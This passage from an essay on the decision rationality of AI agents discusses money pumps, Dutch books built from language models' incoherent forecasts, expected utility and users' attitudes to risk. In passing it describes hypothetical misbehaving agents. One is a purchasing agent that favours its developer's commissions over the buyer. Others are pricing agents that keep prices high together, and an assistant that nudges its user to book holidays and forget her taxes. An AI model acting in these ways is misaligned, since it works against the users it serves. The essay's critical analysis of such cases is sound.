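The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the extra prestige costs only a little salary. But he prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. He starts with A, and the dean charges $20 for every exchange:

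| Exchange | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | $60 |

He accepts every exchange because he prefers what he receives, but he ends up with his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can then repeat the same exchanges.

An academic who knows the dean's plan can avoid being exploited by reasoning backward. He knows that he would accept the third exchange, so accepting the second would leave him back at A and $60 poorer. He would rather keep C and be only $20 poorer, so he makes the first exchange and refuses the second. He has then paid $20 for a contract he prefers to A.

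Gustafsson's answer is to rearrange the offers. The dean now begins by offering to end the meeting for $20, leaving the academic with A. If he refuses, the dean will offer to swap A for B, and if he refuses that too, to swap A for C. Whichever offer he accepts is the last. The academic reasons backward again:

- At the last offer he would take C over A.
- At the second offer he is therefore choosing between B and C, and would take B.
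- At the first offer he is therefore choosing between B and A with $20 gone. If he prefers A to B by more than $20, he pays.

He could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers, but his preferences prevent him from carrying out that plan. This time he pays because he looks ahead.

This version is the better argument that cyclic preferences are irrational. Gustafsson requires the victim to know the whole set-up in advance, since being exploited by someone who knows more than you isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz likewise describes the exploiter as a clever bookie who knows no more than the agent. But a company that uses a purchasing agent cares about its losses even if they don't show that the agent is irrational. The agent usually doesn't know what the next seller will offer, so the simple pump may be the greater practical danger, even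 though it is the weaker argument.

### Would anyone exploit a real model?

A model with contradictory preferences loses money only if somebody finds the contradiction and can trade on it. Andrews and Sarkar stress that nobody can trade on the forecasts they tested, so their "profits" measure incoherence, not financial returns. In their main experiment with GPT-OSS-120B, the guaranteed profit reached 1% of the stakes for only six of the 100 combinations of stock and day. A bettor who paid fees of 1% would have gained nothing from the other 94. The same fee would hardly have protected Mistral Small 3.2, against which the guaranteed profit averaged about 20%.

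The perfect bettor in those calculations also sees every forecast and finds the best combination of bets, which real traders may be unable to do. Dragonevskiy therefore defines coherence by whether bettors with limited abilities can find a Dutch book. Competition also offers some protection, because rival dealers can undercut anyone who charges for pointless exchanges.

However, software is vulnerable in a way that a single confused shopper isn't, because a seller could question a copy of a popular model thousands of times in private, find a cycle in its preferences, and use it against every customer whose agent runs on that model.

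It is uncertain how often models have such cycles. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Llama 2 and 3 with choice experiments designed for people. The models generally satisfied transitivity, and the only violations came from chat and instruction-tuned versions. *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, by contrast, argues that any system that predicts the next word must have intransitive preferences and incoherent probabilities. No finite test can refute this claim, because the contradictions may lie in questions the test doesn't include. But if the contradictions are rare in the choices an agent actually faces, its owner will lose little from them.

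Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) demonstrated the danger with actual language models. According to Andrews, they constructed Dutch books from the models' incoherent probabilities and money pumps from their intransitive preferences. Their corrections are applied to a model's outputs and don't require retraining.

A simple correction of this kind would rescale the probabilities of rain and no rain so that they add up to 1. Preferences are harder to repair. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, reversing any one of the three preferences removes the cycle, so choosing which one to reverse requires knowing what the user wants.

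### Coherence and good goals

A purchasing agent might always choose the supplier that pays its developer the highest commission. Its choices could satisfy GARP perfectly, and no trader could drain its money through a cycle of trades, but it would be serving its developer instead of the buyer. Making it more coherent would only make it better at serving the developer. Andrews cites the finding by Mazeika and colleagues that large models can broadly satisfy the expected utility axioms and still have unappealing goals.

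Payoff maximisation, unlike coherence, specifies a goal, which makes it easier to dispute. A purchasing agent has no money of its own, so it isn't clear whose payoff should count. The natural answer is the user's, but many users also care about other people. For example, a shopper who pays extra for fair-trade coffee is not making a mistake that her agent should correct.

The snow shovel example poses the same difficulty for a business. An agent that maximised the day's profit would raise the price to $20 or more. The owner might refuse, either because she expects to lose angry customers or because she agrees with them that the increase is unfair. Maximising profit over a longer period would account for the first reason, since lost customers reduce later profits, but not for her concern about fairness. What suits the owner may also be bad for others, as when pricing agents keep prices high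 together.

A developer can avoid some of this by training only for coherence and letting each user supply the goals. The agent will still need limits on which goals it accepts, because a coherent agent working for a fraudster does more harm than a confused one.

### Whose attitude to risk?

Suppose an agent must choose, on a user's behalf, between a guaranteed $1,000 and an even chance of $2,200 or nothing. The gamble is worth $1,100 on average, so an agent that maximizes expected value takes it. If the user needs $900 of that money for rent, the gamble gives her a 50% chance of being unable to pay.

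Maximizing expected value works much better for small, repeated decisions. If an agent makes 100 choices between a certain $10 and an even chance of $22, gambling every time earns $1,100 on average, with only about a 3% chance of ending up with less than $900. A large company that makes thousands of minor purchases could reasonably use expected value for all of them. Raman and colleagues' answer key also uses it, which makes an exam easier to mark but is a poor reason to give every user's agent the same attitude to risk.

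The obvious alternative is for the agent to adopt the user's own attitude to risk. If her utility is the square root of the money she receives, the gamble is worth (0.5 × √2,200)² = $550 to her, and the agent should take the certain $1,000. Buchanan and Foster's fine-tuning suggests that a developer could train a model to have a chosen degree of risk aversion, and Andrews cites work by Yamin and colleagues on steering models toward objectives that users specify.

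Finding out the user's attitude is harder, because an agent that infers it from her past choices may learn her mistakes as well. If she makes Allais's choices because she would bitterly regret missing a certain $2,400, her agent should probably respect that, but if she misjudged the difference between a 33% and a 34% chance, it should correct her. Her choices are identical in both cases, so the agent can't tell from them which explanation is right. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that, without further assumptions, a person's behaviour can't even rule out the theory that she is trying to frustrate her own preferences.

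An agent could instead use an idealised attitude, the one the user would have if she were better informed and had thought for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest interpreting people's errors as the result of using limited time and attention sensibly, and giving more weight to choices they thought about for longer. This makes allowances for the user's mistakes, but it also lets the developer replace her attitude with his own and call the result her better judgement.

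For large decisions, it is safest for the agent to ask the user about her preferences and show her what her answer implies. For example, the agent could tell her that, under her current setting, it would choose a certain $600 over a 50% chance of $2,200. If that surprises her, she can change the setting before it costs her anything.

### Is expected utility the right standard?

Andrews cites Zhi-Xuan and colleagues as doubting that rational-choice theory is an appropriate foundation for language models. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a broader argument, rejecting the idea that any AI system must, or should, maximise the expected value of a single utility function.

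Much of the criticism concerns completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy where she risks severe poverty and moving to a rich country without political freedom. She may prefer neither, yet not find them equally good, since adding a small payment to one wouldn't make her prefer it. An adviser trained to always rank the options would invent a preference for her, and might then steer her toward one country before she had made up her mind.

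Defenders of completeness argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can also be money-pumped. Imagine an agent that can't compare a seaside holiday with a mountain holiday. It swaps a seaside holiday and a $50 voucher for a mountain holiday, then swaps that for the same seaside holiday without the voucher. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that the agent can avoid this loss by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. It would then refuse the second swap. The rule requires the agent to remember earlier offers, which is a practical problem for language models because many systems start each session with no memory of the last one.

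*There are no coherence theorems* points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns agents that satisfy their axioms and does not mention exploitation. Anyone who claims that a capable agent must maximise expected utility or lose money therefore needs a separate money-pump argument for each axiom. Gustafsson believes he has compelling arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he finds only an argument that is almost a money pump.

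Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that the theory is demanding and uninformative. For many utility functions, finding the best choice takes more computation than any agent could perform. And one can describe almost any behaviour, even doing nothing, as maximising some utility function.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' alternative is an agent that is coherent within each task but has no preference between tasks. Suppose an assistant earns 10 points for booking a holiday and 2 for completing a tax return, and tries to maximise its total. It has a reason to persuade its user to travel more and forget about her taxes. An assistant that can't compare the two tasks has no such reason, though it will still look for the best flight when she asks for one. They admit that it is unclear how to build such an agent at scale.

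In practice, their position is closer to Andrews's than it first appears. He would test a model for consistency only within a fixed role, and they accept that people will usually trade their values off against one another within a single context. Their objection is therefore weak against training a purchasing agent to compare prices and quantities consistently, but much stronger against training a general adviser to rank everything a person might care about. For the adviser, they would start from the standards that people agree a good assistant should meet.

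### Can developers have both?

The simplest solution is to train one model to make decisions and another to simulate people. With low-rank adaptation, the method used to train Centaur, both could share the same original weights and differ only in a small set of added weights. Developers could then test the first model for consistency and the second for how closely its answers match those people typically give.

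The acting model would still need forecasts of other people's behaviour. Lu and colleagues' selfish agent lost points by offering equal splits because it underestimated how many people would accept less. With a good simulator, the agent could have estimated how likely people were to accept 15 points out of 100, and then calculated which offer would earn more.

A cheaper arrangement uses the base model as the simulator and its post-trained version as the agent. This fits most of the evidence on predicting people, but not the results for Shapira and colleagues' lotteries. Some companies also don't release their base models. A developer would have to compare the two models on the kind of decision involved before relying on this arrangement.

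A group of coherent agents can sometimes simulate people. In games where one player divides money, Horton and colleagues told models to care only about equality, only about the total payoff or only about themselves, and the models chose accordingly. They then used these results to build mixed samples that came closer to human behaviour in more complicated two-stage games. This method works when people differ in what they want, but it won't reproduce mistakes that people make whatever their goals, such as favouring whichever option is labelled the status quo.

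The most ambitious option is to train one model that can predict people's choices without choosing as they do. Economists do this, and Llama 3 70B contains information about people's choices, which suggests that a model could too. But asking for a prediction isn't enough, because post-trained models still did worse than base models when Shapira and colleagues explicitly asked them to predict what people would choose.

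A developer could train a model to distinguish rational choice from human behaviour by pairing each problem with two questions. For Allais's gambles, the model would have to choose for a user with a stated utility function in one question and estimate what share of people choose each gamble in the other. A program would calculate the answer to the first, and experimental records would supply the answer to the second. The main risk is that the model starts choosing like the average participant or predicting that participants will maximize expected utility. Testing would have to include prompts that don't make it obvious which kind of answer the user wants.

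When a decision can be written as a formula, the developer can leave the final choice to an ordinary program. The model estimates the probabilities, including how other people will respond, and the program applies the user's utility function. The user can inspect and change her risk setting, and the model keeps its ability to predict people because its weights don't change. This would also prevent the gap that Zheng found between models' estimates and their choices. It wouldn't correct bad estimates, and it is little help to someone who is choosing between two careers and can't yet say what she wants.
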